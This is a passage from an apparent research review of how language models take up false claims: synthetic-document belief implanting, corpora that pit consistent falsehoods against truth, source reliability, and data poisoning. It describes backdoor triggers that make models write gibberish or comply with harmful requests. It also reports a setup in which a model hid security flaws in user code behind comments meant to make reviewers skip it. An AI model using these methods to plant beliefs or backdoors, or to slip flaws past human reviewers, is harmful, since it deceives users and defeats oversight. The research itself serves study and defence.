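Direct editing did badly throughout. It often implanted one consequence of a claim without the rest, and editing with up to 100 rewordings of each statement did not consistently help. One difficulty is that AlphaEdit requires a compact subject and object. A claim such as "the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment passed narrowly" comes with a vote count, a date and a political background, which the team had to split into separate one-sentence edits.

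Document training was the only method that often passed all three tests, and its success depended on the claim. The table's last column comes from a stricter classifier, which the team tried on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

| Class | Example | Use in related tasks | Under challenge | Could the stricter classifier detect the falsehood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented event after the training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | High | Mostly holds | No, for every claim |
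| Invented event before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | High | Mostly holds | No, for three claims out of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | High | Mostly holds | Yes |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Lower | Often gives way | Yes |

Slocum and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier on 200 general-knowledge questions. For most claims, it labelled the implanted statement true and the real fact false, and it did the same when the claim was only in the prompt. The classifier can therefore label a claim true even if the model gives that claim up in debate.

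For the stricter version, the team implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one model and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the classifier on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. Because its training data included other implanted falsehoods, the classifier could learn what distinguished them, and it detected all but the most plausible ones.

The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" far more often than ordinary web text, and the classifier may have picked up traces of that style. Its results therefore don't prove that the model disbelieved the claims the classifier caught. Including true claims implanted in the same way reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because there is less reason to describe a true claim as surprising.

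### What "brittle" means

Slocum and colleagues call the implanted belief "brittle" when the claim contradicts basic knowledge of the world. A model trained on the gravity documents uses the false inverse-cube law to solve problems. But when someone asks the same model to find the errors in a text about inverse-cube gravity, it identifies the law as an error. The model relies on the claim until something in the conversation raises the question of whether it is true.

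A brittle belief can still affect what a model does. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment telling them to ignore it. The system prompt then told the model to hide security flaws in the code it wrote for users. The model sometimes added such comments, even though it scored close to zero on the side-by-side test of the claim. Putting the claim in the prompt, without document training, had the same effect.

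One likely reason for brittleness is that the documents leave most of the model's older knowledge in place. The model has learned from a great deal of text about planetary orbits and school physics that supports the inverse-square law, and it may use that knowledge when asked to check the claim. Much less of what it knows contradicts an invented withdrawal from BRICS.

Having Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, with instructions to look for contradictions, did not consistently reduce its belief in the implanted claims. This result is an average over six claims, only two of them egregious, so it could hide a drop in those two. The model seldom changed an answer it had settled on early in its reasoning. It sometimes mentioned that 350 °F was common advice and then chose 450 °F anyway.

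### Are plausible claims easier to learn?

The four classes alone can't settle this question. Slocum and colleagues grouped the claims using rules of thumb that roughly track how hard each claim is to implant, so the finding that egregious claims are harder to implant partly follows from how the classes were defined. The classes also mix different kinds of content, and an egregious claim about physics conflicts with far more text than a false report about a golfer does.

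A better test uses the log probability that the model gave, before training, to the false answer in multiple-choice questions on each of the 24 claims. This log probability predicted belief after training fairly well, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.64 on four tests and 0.39 on a fifth. (The paper's caption describes values near 0.6 as r², the share of variation explained, but the graphs label them r. If the graphs are right, the share explained is only about 40%.) The team also asked the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10. These ratings predicted belief poorly on three of the tests, with correlations of 0.2 or less. Their highest correlation, 0.73, was on the test that asked the model to find what was false in a text.

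Such a correlation doesn't mean the model learned more about plausible claims. Suppose training multiplies the odds of every false answer (its probability divided by the total probability of all other answers) by the same factor.

| Probability before training | Odds multiplied by 3 | Odds multiplied by 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 13% |

After strong training, the model nearly always gives the plausible answer and only occasionally the implausible one, even though it has learned both equally well by this measure. As with gain per exposure and first correct answer, the plausible claim reaches a given level of belief sooner, but the model learns no more from each document about it than from each document about the implausible claim.

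Plausibility also appeared to affect how many documents the models needed. For six claims, the team trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The models typically began to believe a claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By 10,000, they largely accepted the more plausible claims when asked about them directly, while belief in the egregious claims kept rising with more documents.

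Implausible claims also needed a greater variety of documents. In another set of runs, the team cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 and repeated each about 20 times, keeping the number of training steps fixed. This barely reduced belief in the more plausible claims, but belief in the claim about code reviewers fell from 80% to 50% on open questions.

The team kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different instructions used to generate them. For claims in general, using more instructions hardly affected answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on related tasks and estimates. O'Neill and colleagues saw the same pattern with 24 examples per fact.

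Agreement among the documents, the fifth sense of fit, also made a large difference. Slocum and colleagues started with deliberately poor documents, some of which were vague or contradicted the description of the false world. Belief rose substantially when they revised the documents only for consistency, and also when they revised them only to state the claim more directly. Making the documents more realistic mattered much less, and replacing invented institutions with famous ones made no clear difference. Wang and colleagues ran into the same issue by accident, because a bug had kept the description from the model writing their first drafts. Revising the drafts seemed to help enormously, but the benefit was more modest once they fixed the bug.

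### Neighbouring beliefs

If a model believes that astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024, it should also assign a higher probability to textbooks changing. One researcher's small study, posted online without peer review, tested whether Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters make this kind of update. It used three of Wang and colleagues' egregious claims, with 40,000 to 80,000 documents for each. A classifier estimated the probability of each statement from the model's internal state.

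| Implanted claim | 3B model: before | After | 8B model: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False advice on baking cakes | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| New dwarf planet in 2024 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| The answers to sums depend on where one is | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.94 |

For each claim, the researcher also wrote 20 statements that the claim should make more likely and 20 negations of such statements. Probabilities that started very low or very high changed more than those in the middle, which seems to show that a low prior probability is not harder to change.

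Part of this is arithmetic, since a statement that starts at 0.05 has much more room to rise than one that starts at 0.95. Measurement error would also pull extreme values towards the middle when the classifier measured them again, although unrelated statements showed no such systematic trend. A large rise also doesn't guarantee a high final probability. The baking advice started lowest in both models and also ended lowest, so these results are compatible with Slocum and colleagues' correlation.

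The measurements of prior belief are doubtful. Before training, the classifier assigned a probability of 0.68 to the claim that arithmetic changes with location, which Wang and colleagues chose because it is absurd. A model asked whether the claim is true would probably not answer yes.

After training on a false claim, the smaller model's average probability for statements that would follow from it rose by 0.05 to 0.27, depending on the claim. The larger model's rose by 0.16 for the arithmetic claim and fell slightly for the other two. The smaller model also changed its answers on unrelated statements, so some of its apparent consistency may have been a general shift in its answers. In the larger model, training on false claims also narrowed the gap between the probabilities it gave to plainly true and plainly false statements, from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on mathematics text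 alone narrowed the gap to 0.75, so the falsity of the claims may not be the main cause.

Similarity to the training text seems to limit how far a change spreads. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted their answers less on questions further in meaning from that text, though the training still affected results on a separate test of gender bias. Slocum and colleagues saw wider effects in their 70-billion-parameter model, where the false law of gravity changed estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. However, they judged written reasoning, where a model can work out a consequence step by step, which it cannot do when a classifier reads a single statement.

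### Absurd claims that models accept

Some claims that look absurd are easy to implant. Another research team fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B, a far larger model, on six invented claims, training a separate copy for each. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and another was that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. The researchers then added warnings before and after each document's text, saying that the story was false and nobody should believe it. They tested belief with 50 questions per claim, some of which challenged the model.

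| Training documents | Answers that treated the claim as true |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Documents stating the claim | 92.4% |
| The same documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents that also gave the true version of events | 39.9% |

The warnings hardly helped, even when they appeared directly before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. The researchers call this negation neglect. Labelling the claims as fiction, or saying they had a 3% chance of being true, didn't work either. But when the model read the same documents in a prompt, it usually understood the warnings and treated the claims as true only 15.3% of the time.

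The training loss helps to explain the difference. A warning before the sentence "Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres" leaves the words in that sentence unchanged, so a training step still makes them more probable. The model could learn to predict those words only after a warning, but the documents don't require this, and later questions contain no warning. A sentence saying that Sheeran "did not win" trains the model on different words. When documents denied the claims this way, belief was 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other. The researchers also found that a model could learn to reject a claim from documents with separate warnings, but this solution was unstable and further training undid it.

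This result may be compatible with the finding that implausible claims are hard to implant. The claim about Sheeran contradicts less of what a model knows than the claim about gravity does, because very little else depends on who won one race. By Slocum and colleagues' definitions, it is closer to an invented recent event, a type of claim they could implant deeply, than to a new law of physics. How many other facts a claim contradicts may matter more than how unlikely it looks on its own, but no experiment has yet varied the two separately.

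Plausibility did matter when the documents gave both a false claim and the true version, with models believing the more plausible claims most often. A member of the team has described, from memory, an unpublished trial in which half the documents asserted a claim and half denied it in the same sentence that mentioned it. Belief in the more egregious claims ended near zero. A model may therefore accept an unlikely story if all its new documents repeat it, but rely on what it already knew if they conflict.

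### How much false text it takes to flip a known fact

Document training usually presents only one version of a claim. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) instead varied the share of false text. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and continued pretraining them on short texts about 52 well-known facts, in the style of news reports, forum posts and other genres. For each fact they chose a false answer of the right type, such as a ball instead of a puck for ice hockey, or Marseille instead of Paris.

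| Share of false text | Answers that flipped to the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21–28% |
| 50% | Over 60% in most models |
| 90–100% | 79–91% |

As the share of false text rose, the models also gave fewer ambiguous answers, so they seem to have adopted the false version rather than become confused. Larger models were again not reliably more resistant. The 3-billion-parameter model resisted best, while the largest model switched to the false version most often when nearly all the text was false.

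The full dataset has about 148,000 items on 212 topics, or about 700 per topic. If the training runs used them evenly, a 10% share means roughly 70 false texts per fact. That is far fewer than the thousands of documents Slocum and colleagues needed, and the facts are among the best known in the world. But the training was also much more aggressive, with a usual learning rate ten times the one Wang and colleagues used for their open models and only four short texts per step.

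What the model appeared to believe also depended on how the researchers asked. In the hockey example, 10% false text was enough to make a model wrongly complete a sentence with "ball", but it answered a plain question wrongly only when all the text was false.

Churina and colleagues conclude that common, general facts flip more easily than specialised ones, which would be surprising if well-supported knowledge resists change. But their evidence is thin. One of the stable "specialised" facts was the word for a doctor who operates on people, which is common knowledge. The text lists the question about the fastest animal among the easiest to flip, but a table lists it among the "best" for reliability, so it isn't clear which way the ranking runs. None of the false answers was absurd, so the experiment can't show whether plausible errors are easier to implant than implausible ones.

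### From thousands of documents to a few

Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from differences in training and testing. After training on perhaps 70 texts, a model can answer one kind of question falsely and still answer another kind correctly. Implanting a belief that survives four turns of debate seems to take far more training, especially when the claim contradicts much other knowledge.

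Slocum and colleagues' smallest run, with 500 documents, comes closest to training on only a few documents, and it was usually too small to produce belief. Even in that run, half of the training text was about one claim, a larger share than a claim would get in pretraining. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a method that uses only 200 to 500 documents per fact but keeps a statement of the fact in the prompt. This produced stronger belief than prompting alone, but the models gave up the belief more easily when challenged than models trained on 10,000 documents did.

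Twenty-four examples were enough for O'Neill and colleagues' models to reason from Zorvathine's odd melting point. Their models were much smaller and the training settings differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The task also differed, because Zorvathine was a new name with no established answer to displace, whereas a model trained on documents about baking cakes at 450 °F has already seen many recipes that give 350 °F. It may therefore take only a handful of documents to teach a model an implausible fact about something new, and far more to overturn a fact it knows well.

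It is still an open question whether plausibility matters as much with a few documents as with thousands. In the odds example above, if training on a few documents tripled the odds of each answer, the plausible answer would often become the model's top one, but the change in the implausible answer would be hard to notice by questioning the model. If training on a few documents works this way, whether the documents appear to have had any effect would depend on the answer's starting probability.

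## Contradictory corpora: whether consistent falsehoods hold their own against the truth

In Slocum and colleagues' study, models learned false claims better when the documents agreed with one another, but those documents also competed with knowledge from pretraining. To isolate the effect of agreement among documents, researchers can train a model from scratch on text that gives equal space to the truth and a falsehood.

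Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, trained small transformers from random weights on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. The models had 3.5 million to 86 million parameters.

In one version of the text, a program made random errors in the wrong solutions by changing one step in a plausible way, so 6x + 15 − 4x might become 2x + 11. In the other version, the wrong solutions to all problems of a given type followed the same coherent false rule. For example, a(b + c) always became ab + c.

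### Why pairwise comparison misleads

A simple test, called pair accuracy, measures how often a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. Suppose the program could make any of ten mistakes on a problem, and a model can't predict which. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text gives 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each wrong one. Its pair accuracy is 100%, because the correct solution is more probable than any single wrong one, but it is as likely to write a wrong solution as the correct one.

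Krestnikov's current version therefore relies on a different measure:

share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + the sum of P(wrong) over every error the program could make]

In the example, the share is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. It is also 50% if a coherent rule puts all the wrong probability on one solution. A share above 50% means the model favours the correct solution more than its frequency in the text would predict. The table shows both measures for random errors.

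| Parameters | Pair accuracy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% |

Only the largest model favoured the correct solutions, and by nine points rather than the 37 that pair accuracy suggests. The smaller models could have low shares without preferring errors, because a model that hasn't learned the mathematics spreads its probability over many wrong solutions. In a related test with 18 possible errors, a 3.5-million-parameter model trained on error-free text scored only 64.1%. A weak preference for the truth could therefore go undetected in small models. In a second corpus, where each problem appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution, the preference showed up at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

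Models of all sizes showed no preference for the truth over the main coherent false rules. When the two solutions were equally long, the models favoured the correct one in 46.7–49.3% of pairs in the first corpus and 49.3–49.9% in the second. When one rule appeared more often than the other, the models favoured the more frequent one. The smallest model favoured the false rule in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed it, and in 90% when 80% did. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one wrong solution.

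Random errors were much less effective as a majority. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct solutions made up 20% of the text but had a 31% share in the 86-million-parameter model, again with length held equal.

With greedy decoding, the largest model solved 52.8% of problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with coherent ones. Part of that gap probably arises because random errors split probability among different wrong answers, making each less likely to rank first. This splitting distorts pair accuracy, but it is a real benefit to someone who sees only the model's top answer.

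### Predictable errors

In these experiments, "coherent" false rules only had to make each wrong answer predictable, and they could contradict each other. In one corpus, every sum was one too high and every difference two too low, so adding a number and then subtracting it no longer led back to the start. The smallest model still chose the correct solution in only 49% of pairs.

The finding that models don't favour the truth over a single false rule has one exception. Krestnikov built a series of false rules that stored between 1 and 64 constants. Against the simplest rule, the correct answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and about 63% in the two smallest models. This rule was as consistent as the others, and Krestnikov doesn't know which of its properties made the difference.

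A later experiment tested predictability more directly, in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Each wrong answer to a multiplication problem was the true product plus one of ten fixed numbers, chosen according to the last digit of one number in the problem. If a 4 meant adding 7, for instance, 23 × 14 would become 329 instead of 322. A model can learn this rule. In a comparison corpus, the choice depended on all the numbers in the problem, in a way that no model managed to learn. The table gives the share of the correct answer on new problems.

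| How the text chose the wrong answer | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One false rule per problem type | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| From the table, by one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| By all the numbers | 56.1% | 54.8% | not run | 53.2% | 54.6% |

The correct answer kept a small advantage only when the models couldn't predict the error. In the third row, the models still gave the correct answer more probability than the wrong answer that the rule selected, although the result may look like a preference for falsehood. At 474 million parameters, the averages imply roughly 43% for the correct answer, 24% for the selected wrong one and a third for wrong answers that the rule would not have produced. The models may have shifted towards the false rule, or they may only have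 become less sure of the right answer. Krestnikov had deleted the models' weights and could not tell which.

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, proposed that training favours whatever has the shortest description, so truth wins when falsehoods take longer to describe. Its evidence included an experiment in which pair accuracy rose from 46.6% to 88.3% as the number of false rules increased from one to ten. But by the share measure, the correct answer did worse as rules were added, falling from 47.9% to 38.7%. The current version withdraws the claim that the preference grows with description length, and offers compression only as an interpretation, not as something the experiments measured.

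### Swapping names in Wikipedia

To test the idea on ordinary text, Krestnikov trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them with names and other details replaced. In one corpus, each item always had the same replacement, as if every "Paris" had become "Cairo". The models chose the original paragraph over the altered one in only 45.9–48.7% of pairs, so they didn't favor the truth over consistent substitutions here either.

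With random replacements, the models chose the original about 70% of the time, but this number has no clear meaning. A typical paragraph had eight replaced items and therefore a vast number of possible false versions, so a model with no preference would favour the original over any single one nearly every time. The share measure doesn't help, because even paragraphs with one replaced item had about 2,800 possible false versions. An 86-million-parameter model trained only on unaltered text gave the correct version just 5.6% of the total. The Wikipedia test therefore supports the result for coherent falsehoods but provides no evidence about random ones.

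### Sources with a record

Krestnikov's main corpora contained no signs of who had written which solution. Real documents carry many such signs, including an outlet's name, layout and style. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can learn from such signs which text to rely on, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*.

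The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on statements about famous people, whose names they replaced with random aliases. A definition such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" meant that xyz stood for Cleopatra. The first word, also a random string, named one of two sources. The first stage of training also included questions and answers about the aliases ("What did xyz do?" "Queen"). These answers always agreed with the definitions from one source and never with those from the other.

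In the second stage, the model saw new definitions from both sources, without any questions. It later answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition came from the source with the good record. The difference was small, but it held across 20 repetitions with different random strings.

The training loss on the two sets of definitions was nearly identical, so the source's record affected how the model used the definitions, not how well it memorised them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a possible reason in the gradients. After the first stage, training on a definition from the good source moved the parameters in a direction more like the one produced by training on the matching questions and answers. In the formula for one training step, this corresponds to a larger K, so the same step on the definition improves the answers more.

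The model relied more on false definitions from a source that was right 95% of the time than on true definitions from a source that was wrong 95% of the time. When each source was right half the time, it made no difference which one a definition came from.

For some questions, however, definitions from a source the model had never seen before worked better than those from the good source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, though the good source did better when they ran both stages together. The evidence that a bad record reduces uptake is therefore stronger than the evidence that a good record increases it.

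### Types of author

A model might group authors on the web by type, since it can't keep a separate record for each one. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that truthful authors share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model could then learn to recognise a truthful type of author and write like one, even on subjects where it has little other evidence about who is right.

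They fine-tuned Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, on true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. On questions that shared no facts with the training set, its share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia didn't help, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. But many of the questions contain a false assumption, so the model could have learned a habit of answering "no", which is often right. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

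In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues invented authors who wrote equations. Each operation had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. In one corpus, some authors were nearly always right and others nearly always wrong. In the other, each of the main authors was right about a different pair of operations. The model then had to complete an author's equations for an operation it had never seen that author use. It gave true answers for a reliable author only when trained on the first corpus, where reliable authors formed a group. When trained on the second, it gave false answers even for the most truthful author, because it copied the most similar author it knew.

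In this account, a model learns true and false claims in the same way. The model learned the habits of unreliable authors just as it learned those of reliable ones. Its internal state contained both the true and the false answer to an equation, and the answer it gave depended on the author it was imitating. If all authors of a certain type share an error, the model should learn that error as part of the type.

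### What later work adds

The best later support comes from Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, with five texts for each version of a person's life. When one version was written like a newspaper and the other like a novel, the model favoured the newspaper version's details 63.9% of the time. It favoured correctly spelled text over misspelled text 59.5% of the time. In separate runs without conflicts, it also learned faster from text in newspaper and scientific styles.

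To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues attributed some biographies to newspapers with invented names. For one group of people, additional texts without a named source supported one newspaper more often than the other. For a second group, the newspapers contradicted each other and no other text showed which was right. The model tended to favor the claims of the newspaper that had more support in the first group, and it had no preference when both had equal support. This is close to Krasheninnikov and colleagues' result, though Li and colleagues used more natural text and a different test.

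Support for the idea of author types is more indirect. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) starts from the related assumption that true statements tend to appear near each other, as do false ones. This pattern was enough for a one-layer transformer to develop an internal distinction between true and false after it had memorised the facts. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that models infer how reliable a source is from evidence spread across the training data, but it offers this to explain the earlier results and does not test them again.

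Experiments with conflicting text in the prompt are less encouraging. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media, but that repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference. None of the models tested in *The SMeL Test* (2025) consistently favoured reliable sources over unreliable ones. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer and larger models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but not at giving reliable sources more weight. A model may handle a source in its prompt differently from one in its training data, so these studies don't contradict the training results. But they are a reason not to assume that a model that has learned a preference from artificial tags can judge real sources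 well.

### A few documents that agree

Suppose ten new documents give the dose of a drug as 20 mg, and ten give the correct dose, 30 mg. If the model has no other information, Krestnikov's results suggest that it will give the two doses about equal probability. If the ten wrong documents each give a different dose, 30 mg will probably be the most probable answer, even if the model has little or no preference for the truth. A small set of false documents has more influence when the documents agree, mainly because their effect is concentrated on one answer.

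When two consistent rules competed, the smallest model followed the more common one. Ten false documents mixed into a corpus with thousands of correct ones should therefore have little effect, even if they agree with one another. They are more likely to affect the model if nothing else covers their subject, or if they come at the end of training, as in synthetic document fine-tuning.

A handful of documents also provides much less evidence than the corpora in these experiments. Krestnikov's corpora repeated each false rule across many problems. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model learned each source's record from about 1,000 aliases, with five questions about each alias. Ten documents are too few to establish such a record, but they could benefit from an existing one by imitating the style or name of a source that the model has already learned to rely on. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn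 that widespread conspiracy theories could have a similar effect, since they can appear to support one another consistently.

Toy mathematics is a poor guide to how models learn other ideas for two more reasons. Krestnikov's models started with no knowledge, so the experiments can't show whether a model learns a coherent false idea more easily when the idea also fits what it has already learned. Researchers can also list the errors a program could make in mathematics and check every answer. In economics or medicine there is no such list of alternatives, and two rival theories may each be right about some things.

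False ideas also have consequences that other text can contradict. A wrong rule for multiplying out brackets survived because nothing else in the corpus depended on the result. When Krestnikov added steps that checked the results against another kind of problem, pair accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9% for the smallest model and from 51.4% to 60.5% for the largest. He did not measure the share in this experiment, so part of the rise may come from how pair accuracy is calculated. If the rise is real, models are more likely to adopt a consistent falsehood when the documents never put it to use.

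## What a small number of documents has been shown to do

Researchers who study data poisoning, which means placing documents in a model's training data to change its behaviour, have found an effect that depends on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of that data. Krestnikov's smallest model, by contrast, followed whichever rule was more common in its training text. If all learning worked that way, a fixed number of documents would matter less as developers trained on more text.

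### 250 documents at every size

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports on 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest had over 20 times as much training text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents at random through the training text, documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase that ordinary text hardly ever contains.

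The team had each model continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average surprisal, so a choice among 50 equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 50. Text is noticeably worse once perplexity rises by 50. With 250 or 500 documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

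The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of the training text 100 and 250 documents make up.

| Parameters | Training text | Share with 100 documents (failed) | Share with 250 documents (worked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0014% | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.00042% | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.00012% | 0.00030% |
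| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.000065% | 0.00016% |

The 250 documents worked in the largest model, but 100 documents failed in the smallest, even though they made up nearly nine times as large a share of the training data. The share therefore can't have decided the outcome.

The larger models in this comparison were also trained on more text, so two opposite effects could have cancelled out. A larger model may learn more from each document, as Chang and colleagues found with OLMo, while extra text dilutes what it learns. The team partly checked for this by training the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. The number of documents still mattered most, but the check covered only a fourfold range in the amount of text.

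Fine-tuning experiments have tested a wider range of dataset sizes on a single model. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to switch from English to German after a trigger, using training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At each size, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the switch work more than 80% of the time. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest.

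For Llama-3.1-8B, which they taught to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, they fitted this formula:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. The formula gives a success rate of 80% with about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000, or about 34 out of 100,000. A computer search picked the formula from many candidates. Others might fit equally well, but any good fit would have to show the same weak dependence on n.

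A likely reason is that the other text is almost unrelated to the trigger. In the formula for one training step, K measures how much training on one prompt changes the answers to another. If K is close to zero for the trigger and an ordinary web page, a model can train on many web pages without changing much what it writes after the trigger.

The effect also depends on how the documents are spread across training steps. In further experiments with Pythia-6.9B, the model needed more poisoned examples in total when more of them shared a training step. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on the new text. If they are right, a hundred documents in one step would have less effect than a hundred documents spread over a hundred steps.

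The team concludes that poisoning gets easier as training sets grow, because an attacker has more places to put documents but doesn't need more documents. That may not hold when training runs are much longer. Chang and colleagues estimated that a gain takes roughly 100 billion tokens to fade. In the 13-billion-parameter run, the 250 documents were only about a billion tokens apart on average, but in a run of 15 trillion tokens, ten times as long as OLMo's, they would be 60 billion tokens apart.

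### Why the number doesn't carry over to beliefs

Before training, a model does not predict anything in particular after the trigger, and no other document contradicts the 250 documents. The model also only has to learn a link between one phrase and one kind of output, because gibberish has no content to remember and no implications.

In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, even 500 documents were usually too few to change a model's belief. The figure of 250 documents is therefore better evidence about new names, such as Zorvathine, than about facts a model already knows.

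The earlier *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) did try to change beliefs during pretraining. The experiment trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poisoned. Some of the poisoned text gave the wrong answer to 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest, and some favoured one brand over a competitor in 50 product comparisons. There was no trigger, so the effect could reach anyone who asked about those subjects.

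The poisoned models preferred the planted answers more often than clean models did, even after instruction tuning and preference training. But the planted text made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, which is 100 million tokens, or about a million per comparison. A million tokens is more than twice the length of all 250 documents in the later experiment combined. The team wrote only 40 training questions for each comparison, so each exchange probably appeared hundreds of times. They didn't test whether less text would also work, so the minimum could be much lower. Their test was also easy to pass, because it only compared the probabilities of two prepared answers and didn't measure how deeply the models held the beliefs.

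### What survives further training

Zhang and colleagues tested three other behaviours, all tied to a trigger: writing gibberish, repeating the user's prompt and complying with harmful requests. The first two survived the later training. The models never became measurably more willing to comply with harmful requests, though the trigger often made their answers incoherent. The team thinks models trained on so little text may not have been capable enough to learn that behaviour.

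They also tried smaller amounts of poisoned text for the gibberish behaviour, which clearly survived at 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens. 100,000 tokens were not clearly enough. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' experiments, where the minimum needed lay between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens. But the earlier experiment used short dialogues, so the same number of tokens meant many more documents. Every model in it also trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so it couldn't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data mattered.

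Souly and colleagues' evidence on persistence comes from Pythia, which they taught to switch to German after a trigger and then trained on ordinary text for at least 1,700 more steps. The switch worked almost every time at first. Its success rate then fell slowly, by an amount that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text. One version's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. With only three versions to compare, they drew no conclusion about which way of mixing makes the behaviour last longest. They didn't test whether the effect of the 250 documents would survive instruction tuning.

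In another run, they trained Pythia on only poisoned text for five steps near the end of its pretraining, about 5,000 examples. The success rate then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of subsequent training steps. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern for invented facts.

Training that directly opposes a behaviour removes it much faster. After Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on 2,000 German questions with English answers, the switch almost never worked. For GPT-3.5, 100 such examples brought the success rate below 30%. However, the team could make these examples only because they knew which behaviour to train against, and a developer who doesn't know about a planted behaviour can't do the same.

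### Scarce and plentiful clean text

Whether share matters may depend on how much other text covers the same subject. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how corrupted text affects a model's predictions of clean text in general. They trained models on various shares of corrupted text and compared each with a clean model of the same design at the same point in training. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed

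Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the corrupted share. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks along with the share. When the share falls to a tenth, the damage falls to a hundredth if a is 2, to a tenth if a is 1, and only to about a third if a is 0.5.

Under standard assumptions a should be 2, because a small shift away from the best parameters does damage in proportion to the square of the shift. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers. Both C and a changed during training and, at comparable points, were higher in larger models. Corrupted data could therefore damage a larger model more than a small one when the corrupted share is high, and less when it is very low.

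To explain exponents below 2, Halder and colleagues solved a much simpler model, a form of linear regression in which a few extreme examples carry much of the useful information. The method limits the influence of any one example to a cap, τ. A low cap throws away useful information, while a high cap lets a corrupted example do more damage. The number q describes how rare extreme examples are. If each feature appears in only a few clean examples, the extra error is roughly

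A × τ^(−q) + B × ε × τ²

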